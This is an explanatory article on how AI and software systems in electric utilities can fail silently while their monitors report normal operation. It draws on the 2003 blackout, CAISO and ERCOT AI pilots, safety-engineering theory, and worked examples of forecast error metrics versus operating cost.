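# Diagnosing AI failures in electric utilities when the software reports normal operation

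## How utilities use AI and how a grid is kept in balance

Electric utilities use artificial intelligence to forecast demand, locate faults on their lines and help staff review maintenance plans. An AI system here means a learned model together with the data feeds, code and interfaces through which a utility uses it. Every monitor on such a system can show normal operation while the grid runs short of power. In an invented example, a utility's forecasting system predicts demand of 5,000 megawatts (MW) for 6 p.m. on a cold evening, and the utility lines up 5,250 MW of supply to allow for error. Demand reaches 5,400 MW, so the operators have to find another 150 MW or disconnect customers. Every indicator is still green because the program ran on time, logged no errors and produced a forecast well within the range the utility permits. The average forecast error for the month also stays at the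 usual 2 percent, because one bad hour among 720 hardly changes it.

A silent failure is a loss of service that raises no alarm in the system that causes it. Service here means supplying customers, holding frequency and voltage steady, and keeping enough capacity in reserve. Few public cases of silent failure involve AI. Most of the well-documented ones come from ordinary software or from protective relays, which disconnect equipment when something goes wrong. But AI systems take their inputs from the same machinery and act through it, so this section describes that machinery first.

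### Supply, demand and frequency

The wires of a grid store no electricity, so power plants and batteries have to deliver what customers are drawing at every moment. When they deliver too little, the spinning generators make up the difference with energy from their own motion and slow down. Frequency measures that speed in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), and is normally 60 Hz in North America. Too much supply raises it. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a teaching text from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's reliability standards, compares each interconnected grid to one large machine in which all the generators pull together. North America has four of these grids, and when a power plant trips offline, the frequency drops throughout its grid.

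Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper on transmission and distribution, give 59.8 to 60.2 Hz as a typical range for grid frequency. They warn that an AI model has to treat a drop of 0.2 Hz, a third of one percent, as a major event. A general-purpose model could easily mistake such a small change for noise.

Several mechanisms keep frequency steady, each acting more slowly than the last. In the first seconds, the momentum of the generators slows any change in frequency. Then governors, the speed controls on individual generators, open the throttle. At a typical setting, a generator would go to full output if frequency fell by 3 Hz, so a 600 MW plant with room to spare adds about 20 MW when frequency falls by 0.1 Hz. Governors stop the fall but don't bring frequency back to 60 Hz. Control-room software restores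 it over the next one to ten minutes. From ten minutes to hours, operators bring in more capacity and replace the reserves they have used.

That further capacity is reserve, generation that operators hold ready to cover forecast errors and equipment failures. Operators need it constantly because, according to NERC, losing a generator is a daily event. If reserve runs out and frequency keeps falling, relays automatically cut off blocks of customers to protect the rest of the grid. A forecast error uses reserve before it disturbs frequency. On the invented evening above, the first 250 MW of unexpected demand could leave frequency close to 60 Hz, so a person watching only the frequency display would notice nothing.

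Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, by contrast varies from place to place. It can be too high on a street full of rooftop solar panels and too low a few streets away. Utilities commonly have to keep it within 5 percent of its nominal value, and raising it at one point also affects neighboring points.

Several organizations share the work of running a grid. A utility owns lines, and sometimes power plants, and serves customers. A system operator balances supply and demand across an area that may contain many utilities. For example, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages 90 percent of the state's load and about 1,250 generating units, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Vendors supply equipment and software to both utilities and system operators, and increasingly supply the AI models too.

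### One decision from sensor to power plant

Suppose a gas plant is producing 120 MW at 4:50 p.m. and should be producing 180 MW by 5:00. The numbers are invented, but the steps are typical.

Sensors in substations measure voltage and current on the lines. Telemetry, the stream of measurements from field equipment, carries the readings to the control room, where the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects them. Most SCADA systems poll their data points one after another and complete a full round every two to six seconds, so the readings in any one picture of the grid come from slightly different moments. NERC considers this good enough for balancing. Some readings will also be missing or wrong.

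The state estimator is the program that turns this patchwork into one consistent description of the grid. Its unknown, *x*, is the set of voltages at all the substations, including their timing relative to one another. Given a trial value of *x* and a model of the network, the laws of circuits determine what each meter ought to read, *h*ᵢ(*x*). The program searches for the *x* that minimizes

Σ (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))² / *σ*ᵢ²

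where *z*ᵢ is the actual reading of meter *i* and *σ*ᵢ its typical error, so that accurate meters count for more. For a toy version, imagine a substation with one line in and two lines out. The meters read 100 MW in, and 60 and 46 MW out, which cannot all be right. If the meters are equally accurate and losses are negligible, the best fit is 102 in, and 58 and 44 out. A large leftover misfit points to a faulty meter. The check has a blind spot, though. If the incoming meter and one outgoing meter both read 10 MW too low, the books still balance and the error passes through. The network model can be wrong as well, for instance if it shows a switch as closed that a crew has opened.

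The estimator calculates the grid's current state, so a decision about 5:00 also requires a forecast. Suppose the forecast is that load will rise by 40 MW and solar output will fall by 20 MW as the sun goes down. Other sources must then produce 60 MW more. Dispatch software looks for the cheapest combination of plants that meets the forecast without overloading any line, and here it assigns all 60 MW to the gas plant. The control room sends the plant a new target of 180 MW, the plant's controller admits more fuel, and the turbine drives its generator harder. Substation sensors register the increased power flow within seconds.

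Between rounds of dispatch a faster program, automatic generation control, corrects for whatever the forecast missed. It works from a quantity called the area control error (ACE). Leaving out two small correction terms, NERC's formula is

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10*B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

The constant *B*, a negative number in MW per 0.1 Hz, expresses how much the area must help its neighbors hold frequency. In NERC's example, *B* is −50, the area has bought 300 MW from outside but is drawing 310 MW, and frequency is 60.01 Hz. ACE is then (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01 = −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more.

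If the meter on the connecting line in that example read 300 instead of 310, ACE would come out at +5, and the program would lower generation when it should raise it. The arithmetic would be right, and the command would be small and ordinary. Operators guard against this by comparing these fast readings with more accurate hourly meters, and one of the terms omitted from the example corrects for the difference. Still, the error has the form of a silent failure, even though no AI is involved.

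### Where AI enters the chain

Forecasting is the most established use. ERCOT staff built two forecasting tools, one for how much charge Texas batteries hold and one for large industrial loads that can change their consumption quickly. Each tool forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. It averages the forecasts of several conventional machine-learning models, and a separate neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT staff use the results to spot and analyze problems in the market. In South Carolina, the utility Santee Cooper has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

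Hydro-Québec was more cautious. According to the business site Verdict, the utility runs an AI model in parallel with its older one so that people can investigate any large disagreement between them. It plans to retire the older model once staff are confident in the new one. This is a reasonable way to introduce a model, but disagreement between the two also serves as an alarm, which the utility would lose by retiring the older one.

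Earlier in the chain, ERCOT is developing an AI tool to catch bad data. Its market staff found that most pricing anomalies came from erroneous inputs to the dispatch software. The existing checks follow fixed rules, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. These were failures of data and ordinary software, and AI is the proposed remedy. In August 2025, ERCOT had only early results from the tool, but they were encouraging.

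AI also helps coordinate equipment that customers own. A home battery can discharge during the evening peak and a solar inverter can help hold voltage, but thousands of them need a common schedule that fits the limits of the local lines and the owners' preferences. The software that does this is called a distributed energy resource management system. Stewart and colleagues list products from GE Vernova, Uplight and Kraken that use AI for it. They also list the GE Vernova product for fault location, in which a model uses sensor data to identify which stretch of line has failed so that crews know where to look. Their list is a catalog of what vendors sell, so it is weak evidence of how much any utility relies on these products or how well they work.

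Stewart and colleagues also sort AI by how a utility gets it. Large utilities can build and test their own models. Smaller ones tend to buy them, and often lack the bargaining power to get a vendor to make changes. AI can also come in field devices. The meter maker Itron, for example, is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. These categories overlap, since Dairyland Power Cooperative built a private language-model service for itself and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. The source of a model matters a good deal after a failure, because an engineer can inspect the code and training data of an in-house model but has to ask the vendor about a purchased one.

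### The California outage pilot

Grid operators adopted language models later than forecasting models. The best-described case is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid and handles hundreds of outages a day. An outage here usually means that an owner takes a line or generator out of service, for maintenance or after a fault, and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone loses power. Engineers check each outage request against other records because later market and reliability studies use the details, and a wrong entry can cause problems in real time.

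CAISO bought its tool, Genie, from Open Access Technology International (OATI). In July 2025, the energy news site Latitude Media, relying mostly on an OATI executive, described Genie as a set of agents, meaning programs built on language models that each handle one task. One agent picks out operational keywords from requests and free-form notes and flags discrepancies. Another searches past outages for similar cases, and others write nightly summaries. The models run in OATI's own data centers. At the time, CAISO's operators were testing four agents separately, after OATI had prepared artificial test cases. The plan was to make Genie available inside CAISO's outage software by December 2025.

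OATI's executive said that California would be the first state to actively manage power outages with AI. CAISO describes a more modest role for AI. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that suggestions will remain advisory and that operators will keep the final decision. Their design retrieves relevant documents and has the model answer from them, with references. This reduces the risk of invented answers but does less to prevent omissions. One sample query is for maintenance requests that could limit Path 66, a major transmission route, on the following day. If the answer listed four of five requests, each with a correct reference, an operator would have little reason to suspect that one was missing.

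According to Latitude Media, CAISO's first measure of success was the time operators spend reviewing outages. That is sensible for a tool meant to save labor, but review time would also fall if operators checked less. A second measure is therefore needed, such as the share of faulty requests that reviewers catch with and without the tool.

### Advice and automatic action

Automatic control of the grid is decades old. Governors, automatic generation control and the relays that cut off customers all act without human approval, and none of them needs a learned model. The possibility of including a learned model in that control loop is new.

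Advice and action are also hard to separate. Genie's output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. A load forecast often goes straight into dispatch software, which uses it to set targets for power plants. Operators can usually override the forecast, but nobody approves each number. Home batteries are a clearer example of AI acting without approval, since no operator could review thousands of individual instructions every few minutes.

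For the grid as a whole, Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that utilities were still cautious about fully autonomous AI optimization because of safety concerns. Researchers have studied models that learn control by trial and error in simulation. In hybrid designs, a neural network proposes an action and a conventional program checks it against physical limits before it takes effect. Neither CAISO nor ERCOT describes a learned model that sets the output of large power plants on its own.

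Stewart and colleagues report one success in automatic operation, at Entergy Louisiana. An AI system there uses smart-meter data to predict which neighborhood transformers are close to failure, so that the utility can replace them early. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. But replacing a transformer on the model's recommendation is done by people, and utilities have long rerouted power automatically with switches that follow fixed rules, so it is unclear how many of the 536 prevented outages are due to the learned model.

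In October 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) still listed demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance work as current applications. It reported that outputs that were inconsistent or could not be audited were holding back wider use. A month earlier, New York's auditors had warned of utilities' growing dependence on AI. Federal funding, however, is encouraging wider use. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

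People in the industry disagree about why AI adoption has been slow. ERCOT attributes it partly to models whose reasoning its engineers cannot follow. Advocates of the new tools, quoted in E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient*, blame regulators who have turned down utilities' proposals for years. One of those advocates has an interest in the answer because he or she runs an organization that connects technology firms with utilities. The two explanations are compatible, since a regulator has good reason to hesitate over a tool whose decisions the utility itself cannot explain.

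## What it means for a system to be healthy

When a utility describes an AI system as healthy, or as operating within safe limits, it may mean that the program is running properly (software health), that the model's scores are in their usual range (model health), that every output is inside its permitted range (output limits), or that the grid is getting what it needs (service). Different people check these four conditions, at very different speeds, and a system can meet one condition while failing the next.

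### From software health to service

Software health is the easiest to check. Every few seconds, a monitoring program confirms that the forecasting program is running, on time and free of logged errors, and pages the IT staff if it isn't. The monitor doesn't check whether the forecast is accurate. Suppose a weather supplier switches its feed from Fahrenheit to Celsius one July afternoon. (This case and the next are invented.) It is 95°F outside, so the feed delivers 35, which the program reads as 35°F, an ordinary temperature for January. The program keeps running, but its model forecasts a winter load of 3,900 MW, while customers draw 5,200 MW.

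Model health would reveal this error, but late. Data scientists at the utility or the vendor score a forecast by comparing it with what happened, so they can't score a forecast made at 10 a.m. for 6 p.m. the next day until 32 hours later. Most scores are also averages, which can hide a single bad output. For example, a learned model that schedules a 50 MW battery might differ from the ideal schedule by only 1 MW on average. If it sends a command for 52 MW one afternoon, the average barely changes, but the battery can't deliver that much. Stewart and colleagues advise utilities to judge models on whether their outputs make physical sense as well as on accuracy, and one of their examples of a physically impossible output is a forecast of negative load.

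A check on output limits works faster than any score. Engineers set the range in advance, and the battery's controller compares each command with it in a fraction of a second, reducing a command of 52 to the limit of 50. But the range has to be wide enough for every ordinary day, and the check can't detect a wrong value inside it. On the cold evening described earlier, the forecast of 5,000 MW was well within range, but demand reached 5,400 MW.

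Control-room staff at the utility and the system operator are responsible for service. They see frequency within seconds and usually learn of customers without power within minutes, from phone calls or smart meters. They have more difficulty seeing whether the grid could survive its next equipment failure, because nothing has gone wrong yet. To check, they use contingency analysis software, which simulates the loss of each major line and power plant in turn. A grid can fail that test while every customer still has power, so counting customers without power isn't enough to measure service.

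Service can also continue when the other three fail. If the forecasting program crashes at noon and an operator uses yesterday's load curve instead, customers will probably notice nothing.

*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) similarly distinguishes operability, whether a system runs within its specified profile, from functionality, the probability that it completes its function. According to the paper, current methods for assuring AI-based systems define only operability. In one of its examples, a program has to switch on the ventilation when a thermistor reads above 70 degrees. If the thermistor sticks at 65 while the room heats to 80, the program still meets that requirement. System health is only one of the five areas in which the paper says such systems can fail. The others are prediction, detection, monitoring and human factors.

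### Silent failure

A failure is silent if the system that causes it doesn't report it, even if people notice the effects elsewhere. For example, customers may be phoning the utility while the forecasting system's monitors show normal operation. An engineer who starts with that system's error log will find it empty.

Other kinds of failure are visible to operators in the control room. If bad temperature data crash a forecasting program, its monitor pages an engineer and the operators know they have no forecast. In a fail-safe stop, the program instead detects that the readings are stale, withholds its forecast and hands over to a simpler method. The operators then know they are getting a cruder forecast. Stewart and colleagues recommend this kind of handover whenever an output leaves its expected bounds or the model's reported confidence is low.

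A third possibility is a visible decline, in which the sensor drifts by a degree a week and the daily forecast error climbs from 2 to 4 percent over a month on a chart that somebody reads. In a silent failure, the feed freezes at a believable value, and the program keeps delivering forecasts that are on time and believable but wrong.

A visible decline can become a silent failure if nobody reads the chart. A fail-safe stop can also become silent if the software switches to the simpler method without notifying anyone.

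### The blackout of August 14, 2003

One of the best-documented silent failures on a power grid happened in Ohio and involved ordinary software, not AI. On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut off an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's beginnings to the utility FirstEnergy and reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute.

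FirstEnergy's operators relied on a program that alerted them, by sound and on screen, to important changes, such as a line disconnecting. The last valid alarm came in at 2:14 p.m. The program then got stuck on one event while new ones queued behind it. FirstEnergy had nothing to warn anyone that the alarms had stopped.

At 2:41 the server hosting the alarm program went down, which automatically paged the IT staff. The software, including the stalled alarm program, moved to a backup server, which went down 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, could now take up to 59 seconds. At 3:08 the IT staff finished restarting the main server. Startup diagnostics confirmed that all the expected processes were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program, though running, was still frozen. According to *August 14,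 2003, Blackout*, the investigation by the industry body NERC, a full test of the critical functions would have revealed this at 3:08. Nobody ran one or told the operators that the servers had failed.

FirstEnergy lost three major transmission lines when each touched an overgrown tree. The Harding-Chamberlin line tripped at 3:05 while carrying 44 percent of its rated power. Hanna-Juniper tripped at 3:32, at 88 percent. Star-South Canton tripped at 3:41, above its normal rating but at 93 percent of its emergency rating. Engineers set the ratings to stop wires from overheating and sagging, but a line operating within its rating can still hit a tree that is too tall.

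After 3:05, losing one more line or a large power plant could have pushed other lines past their emergency limits. Customers still had power and FirstEnergy's operators didn't know about the risk, but NERC's rules gave the company 30 minutes to reduce the load on those lines.

FirstEnergy's operators saw a quiet afternoon. While the servers were down, the chart recorders in the control room kept scrolling, with each pen drawing a flat line at the last value it had received. The lack of printed alarms was a clue because, as NERC points out, scores of routine ones would normally have printed in that time. At 2:32 the neighboring utility American Electric Power called to ask about a line that had briefly tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it and let the matter drop. American Electric Power called again at 3:19, now with confirmation from equipment at the site, and a FirstEnergy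 operator replied that without an alarm they saw no problem.

At 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the last alarm, an operator told the IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating and that they had "something seriously sick." This was how the IT staff learned that the alarms were out. Another major line, Sammis-Star, tripped just before 4:06, after which the collapse was difficult or impossible to stop.

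The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid, should have been a second safeguard. Shortly after noon, its state estimator produced a result with a large misfit because its network model showed an out-of-service line as connected. An analyst stopped the estimator from running automatically every five minutes while fixing the problem, got a good result at 1:00, then forgot to turn the automatic runs back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 2:40. By then a line outside MISO's area had tripped, so the model was wrong again. An engineer correctly identified that line, but an operator mistakenly said it was in service. MISO's contingency analysis didn't succeed until 3:41, and the tools returned to full automatic operation at 4:04.

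Unlike FirstEnergy's alarm program, MISO's estimator flagged its own bad results, but staff still needed most of the afternoon to correct them. People can act on a fault they can see only if they also have time and correct information.

Finding the fault in the alarm program took about eight weeks, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). About half a dozen people at GE Energy, which made the software, searched roughly a million lines of code with FirstEnergy and outside consultants. They reproduced the stall in a laboratory by adding delays to the program while feeding it alarms. Two processes had written to the same data structure at the same moment, an error known as a race condition. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and the software had run for more than three million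 hours at various utilities without the error appearing.

How much the stall contributed is debatable. GE Energy (2004) objected to reports that its software had caused the blackout and said that operators had access to accurate information at monitoring points. NERC also blamed people and organizations rather than the alarm program. GE has a point, because most of FirstEnergy's control system kept collecting good data, and operators could have gone through their displays one by one if they had known the alarms were out. Without knowing that, they had no reason to check. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that deliberately cutting off 500 to 1,000 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41 would have kept the Sammis-Star line from tripping, but no operator would do that on an afternoon that looked normal.

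### Availability, accuracy and delay

Stewart and colleagues divide an AI system's performance into three parts. Availability is the share of operating time in which the system works and can process its inputs. Accuracy is its ability to produce correct forecasts, classifications and warnings, including when the data are poor. Delay is the time from measurement to usable output, in both typical and worst cases.

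Poor availability can hold up protective action on the grid, poor accuracy can lead to wrong decisions, and a long delay can make a correct answer useless. How much each matters depends on the task. A utility that loses its fault-location tool can probably find the fault by hand, whereas an inaccurate tool may send a crew to dig in the wrong place. If a battery has to respond within one second and its data take five seconds to arrive, the utility has to redesign the system, but a planning study can tolerate that delay.

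This breakdown works well for the alarm program. By Stewart and colleagues' definition, the program became unavailable when it stopped processing its inputs at 2:14, regardless of what the diagnostics showed at 3:08. A utility that measured availability this way, for instance by sending a test event through the program and waiting for the alarm, would have caught the fault.

The cold evening is harder to fit into this scheme. The forecasting system was available, its forecast arrived on time and its average error was 2 percent, so it passes on all three counts. The scheme traces harm to the grid back to a shortfall in availability, accuracy or speed. It leaves out harm that occurs when all three are satisfactory, either because the accuracy score doesn't measure what the decision depends on or because several systems that each work properly produce a bad result together. It also leaves out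 whether anyone would notice the problem. Stewart and colleagues mention some of these dangers elsewhere in their paper, where they warn about AI systems that respond in unison and destabilize the grid, and about operators who rely on automation so much that they miss hidden failures.

### Why sound parts don't guarantee service

Someone who trusts a row of green indicators is relying on an argument, usually without spelling it out:

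1. Each part of the system meets its specification.
2. The specifications together cover what the grid needs.
3. So the grid gets what it needs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 is false. Health checks can provide very good evidence for premise 1, but they provide no evidence for or against premise 2.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are events involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Under these definitions, a part that meets its specification has not failed, even if the result is an accident.

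One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software was required to turn off the descent engines when it received a signal from the landing legs. The legs sent that signal while they were still unfolding, so the software turned off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. More reliable legs or software would not have saved it, since both worked as specified. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

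The electricity industry uses "reliability" differently from Leveson. The word in NERC's name refers to a grid that keeps its customers supplied. In Leveson's terms, that is closer to safety, because a blackout is an unplanned and unacceptable loss even if nobody gets hurt.

Under her definitions, the cold evening is a counterexample. The specification for the forecast was an average error of about 2 percent, with each value in range and on time. The utility's rule was to hold a reserve of 5 percent on top of the forecast. Both met their specifications, but demand came in 8 percent above the forecast. Premise 1 is true and the conclusion is false, so premise 2 is false. An average error of 2 percent allows an occasional error of 8 percent, and no one had specified that the reserve should cover such errors.

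MISO's software is a real example, though again one without AI. MISO monitored important groups of lines with a tool that got its outage data from a NERC data exchange. No rule set a deadline for reporting outages to the exchange, and some companies updated it only once a day. So the exchange could meet its requirements with old data, and the tool could process those data as designed, but MISO used the result to monitor the grid in real time. After 3:05 the tool still treated the Harding-Chamberlin line as in service. With current data, according to NERC, it would have shown the danger of an overload as early as 3:10, half an hour before FirstEnergy's operators realized that their alarms were out.

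The trees are a less clear case. FirstEnergy cleared vegetation on a five-year cycle, as was common in the industry, and NERC had no standard for the distance between trees and lines. A study for the Task Force concluded that the company's practices were within industry norms but considered those norms inadequate. NERC, however, listed FirstEnergy's tree management as a cause of the blackout.

Premise 1 was also false in 2003, because the alarm program did not do its job. The blackout as a whole is therefore a poor counterexample to the argument, and MISO's monitoring tool is a better one.

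*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies Leveson's distinction to AI. It argues that engineers can analyze the reliability of a model in isolation, but that safety is a property of the wider system in which the model operates. A vendor can therefore honestly certify that a forecasting model meets its specification without knowing how much reserve the utility holds. Such a certificate is no evidence that the model and the reserve are adequate together.

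### Would better specifications close the gap?

An engineer might reply that this only shows the specifications were poor. If the utility wrote down everything the grid needs, premise 2 would be true and the argument would succeed.

On the cold evening, one more requirement, such as a rule that forecast plus reserve must cover demand in all but one hour in a thousand, would have exposed the weakness. To meet it, someone would have had to compare the reserve with the largest forecast errors instead of the average one.

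Engineers can also find requirements of this kind with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on Leveson's work. As *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains, analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and work backward to the constraints that would prevent them. They also look for control actions, taken or omitted, that could lead to a loss. For the cold evening, the loss is customers without power, the hazard is that available supply falls below what demand might turn out to be, and the constraint is the one-in-a-thousand rule. Releasing a spare power plant at 4 p.m. because of an unusually uncertain forecast would be an unsafe control action. The analysts could work all of this out without knowing how the forecasting model works internally.

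There is some evidence that the method works. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in existing services. Google judged that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made this judgment in hindsight, and it concerned computing services rather than a power grid.

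The reply works less well for the alarm program, which had a clear purpose but failed to raise alarms because of a bug. A manager at GE Energy doubted that more testing would have found the bug. Peter Neumann of SRI International, a research institute, thought that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on robust software. Neither was asking for a better description of what an alarm program should do. A requirement for the control room as a whole would have helped, for example that operators must know within a few minutes if alarms stop working. A watchdog, a separate program that checks another one, could have met that requirement without anyone having to foresee the race condition.

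Specifications also depend on assumptions about the conditions of use. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, we don't say that the brakes failed. They did what they were designed to do, in a situation they weren't designed for. When FirstEnergy calculated the emergency ratings of many of its lines, it assumed that a wind of 6.3 feet per second would cool them. On the afternoon of the blackout, the wind in parts of the Akron area was between 0 and 2 feet per second, so the assumption didn't hold there.

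The difficulty is even greater for a learned model. A programmer can list the events that should trigger an alarm, but nobody can list the correct load forecast for every combination of weather, weekday and customer behavior, especially combinations that have never occurred. The specification for a forecasting model is therefore usually an average error on past data. Valiaveedu makes the related point that it is hard to establish how likely an AI system is to do its job in rare or new situations that its training data barely cover.

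Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but they argue that hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accidents and that some protections work regardless of the cause. A shipping company can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink. Similarly, the relays that cut off blocks of customers when a grid's frequency falls respond to a shortage of power whether a bad forecast or a broken generator caused it. But each such protection covers only one kind of trouble. Parts of northern Ohio had these relays on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, but FirstEnergy's emergency was overloaded lines, not a shortage of power, and the region had few other automatic safeguards.

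## Why an accurate forecast can lead to a bad decision

On the cold evening described earlier, the utility ran short of power even though its forecasting system had its usual good accuracy score. An accuracy score measures how far forecasts were from what happened. The utility's costs depend on what it did with each forecast, so a small average error can come with a very large bill.

### Measures of error and of cost

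Forecasters commonly use three measures of error. If *f*ᵢ is the forecast for hour *i*, *y*ᵢ the actual load and *n* the number of hours, then

mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/*n*) Σ |*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|

mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) = (100/*n*) Σ |*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ| / *y*ᵢ

root mean square error (RMSE) = √[(1/*n*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²]

MAE is the average size of the forecast error in megawatts. MAPE expresses each error as a percentage of the actual load, so that small and large utilities can be compared. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. If three forecasts are off by 10, 10 and 100 MW, the MAE is 40 MW and the RMSE is about 58 MW. All three measures are the same whether a forecast is too high or too low by a given amount, and none includes a price.

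To put a price on forecast errors, Zhang, Wang and Hug (2021), in *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*, simulate the decisions that follow from a forecast. One program schedules power plants for the forecast load. A second program then corrects the schedule to meet the actual load, using whatever plants and batteries can still respond, and cuts off customers if it has to. The total is *C*(*f*). Running the first program on the actual load gives *C*(*y*), the cost with a perfect forecast. The extra cost that the forecast error causes is then, in percent,

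100 × [*C*(*f*) − *C*(*y*)] / *C*(*y*)

A utility can work out what a day cost from its bills, but it has to simulate what the day would have cost with a better forecast. This is one reason why utilities and vendors quote costs much less often than error scores, which require only the forecasts and the actual values.

### Two forecasters with the same average error

In a hypothetical example, load is a flat 4,000 MW for 24 hours, and the utility holds 150 MW of reserve on top of the forecast. Forecaster A misses by 50 MW every hour, too high half the time and too low the other half. Forecaster B misses by 20 MW in 20 of the hours, also split evenly between too high and too low, but forecasts 200 MW too low in each of the other four hours, which are in the evening. Both have an MAE of 50 MW, or 1.25 percent of load.

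Suppose each megawatt-hour (MWh) of over-forecast costs $20 because the utility started plants it didn't need. Each MWh of under-forecast costs $60 while the reserve lasts. Once the reserve runs out, the utility has to disconnect customers, which costs $5,000 per MWh.

A's over-forecasts cost 12 × 50 × $20 = $12,000 and its under-forecasts cost 12 × 50 × $60 = $36,000, for a total of $48,000. B forecasts better than A in the 20 ordinary hours, which cost only $16,000. But in each of the four evening hours, B uses up the whole reserve, which costs 150 × $60 = $9,000, and leaves 50 MW of customers without power, which costs 50 × $5,000 = $250,000. Those four hours cost $1,036,000, which brings B's total to $1,052,000, about 22 times A's.

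RMSE does distinguish A (50 MW) from B (about 84 MW), and ranking them by it would correctly favor A. But B's RMSE is only about two-thirds higher, which gives no way to infer the factor of 22. No score calculated from forecasts and loads alone could give that factor, because it also depends on the utility's reserve. If the utility held 200 MW of reserve instead of 150, B's errors would cost $64,000, but its error scores would not change.

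If serving the day's load with a perfect forecast would have cost $2.88 million, or $30 per MWh, A raises that cost by 1.7 percent and B raises it by 37 percent. An investigator would also want to know why B goes wrong every evening, but an MAE of 1.25 percent would not prompt anyone to look into it.

### Why equal errors cost different amounts

B's evening errors are expensive partly because they are under-forecasts. If B had forecast 200 MW too much in those four hours, its MAE and RMSE would be the same, but its errors would cost $32,000, less than A's. *Decision-Focused Learning for Future Power System Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from a small constructed dispatch problem, in which forecasting 3 percent too little costs more than forecasting 5 percent too much. If the forecast is too low, too few plants may be running when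 the load arrives, and many plants take hours to start.

A simple remedy would be to add 50 MW to each of B's forecasts. This would raise B's MAE from 50 to 67 MW but lower the cost of its errors to $56,000, because the reserve would then cover the evening shortfalls.

| Forecasts | MAE | RMSE | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 MW | 50 MW | $48,000 |
| B | 50 MW | 84 MW | $1,052,000 |
| B, with evening errors over instead of under | 50 MW | 84 MW | $32,000 |
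| B, with 50 MW added to every hour | 67 MW | 79 MW | $56,000 |

The average also doesn't show how rare the bad hours are or how large their errors are. In *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, Hong and Lee (2026) calculate how much reserve would have covered the under-forecast in 99.5 percent of hours. That amount is 50 MW for A and 200 MW for B. They tested several kinds of neural network on California load data from November 2023 to November 2025 and found that models with comparable MAPE could need materially different amounts of reserve. A utility can easily calculate this measure from records it already keeps, so it could also use the measure to trigger an alarm.

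Finally, a limit in the network can make the cost of a forecast error jump. Suppose a city gets its power from distant plants at $30 per MWh, over a line that can carry 500 MW. (The numbers are invented.) On Monday the forecast is 480 MW and demand is 495 MW. The line carries the extra 15 MW at the ordinary price, so the error costs nothing. On Tuesday the forecast is 495 MW and demand is 510 MW. The distant plants may have capacity to spare, but the line is full, so the last 10 MW have to come from an emergency generator in the city at $1,000 per MWh. With a correct forecast, the utility would have started a cheaper local plant in advance, at $100 per MWh. Tuesday's error therefore costs 10 × ($1,000 − $100) = $9,000 an hour, although it is the same 15 MW as Monday's and a slightly smaller percentage of demand.

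Learned models can run into the same problem when they judge the grid's limits instead of forecasting load. In *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations*, Xu, Chu and Teng (2025) simulated a year of daily schedules on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test network with 14 points (buses) where lines, plants or customers connect. They trained models to judge whether a schedule would keep the grid stable, and had the scheduling software reject any schedule that the model judged unstable. They forced one model, a simple statistical one, to catch every unstable training example. It let no unstable schedules through, and its schedules cost an average of £20,391 a day. A small neural network also let none through, but its schedules cost only £17,668 a day. The simple model's schedules cost more because it had also ruled out 13 percent of the safe operating points. With the neural network,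 however, the software needed about 55 seconds to find a schedule instead of one second.

### How closely accuracy and cost move together

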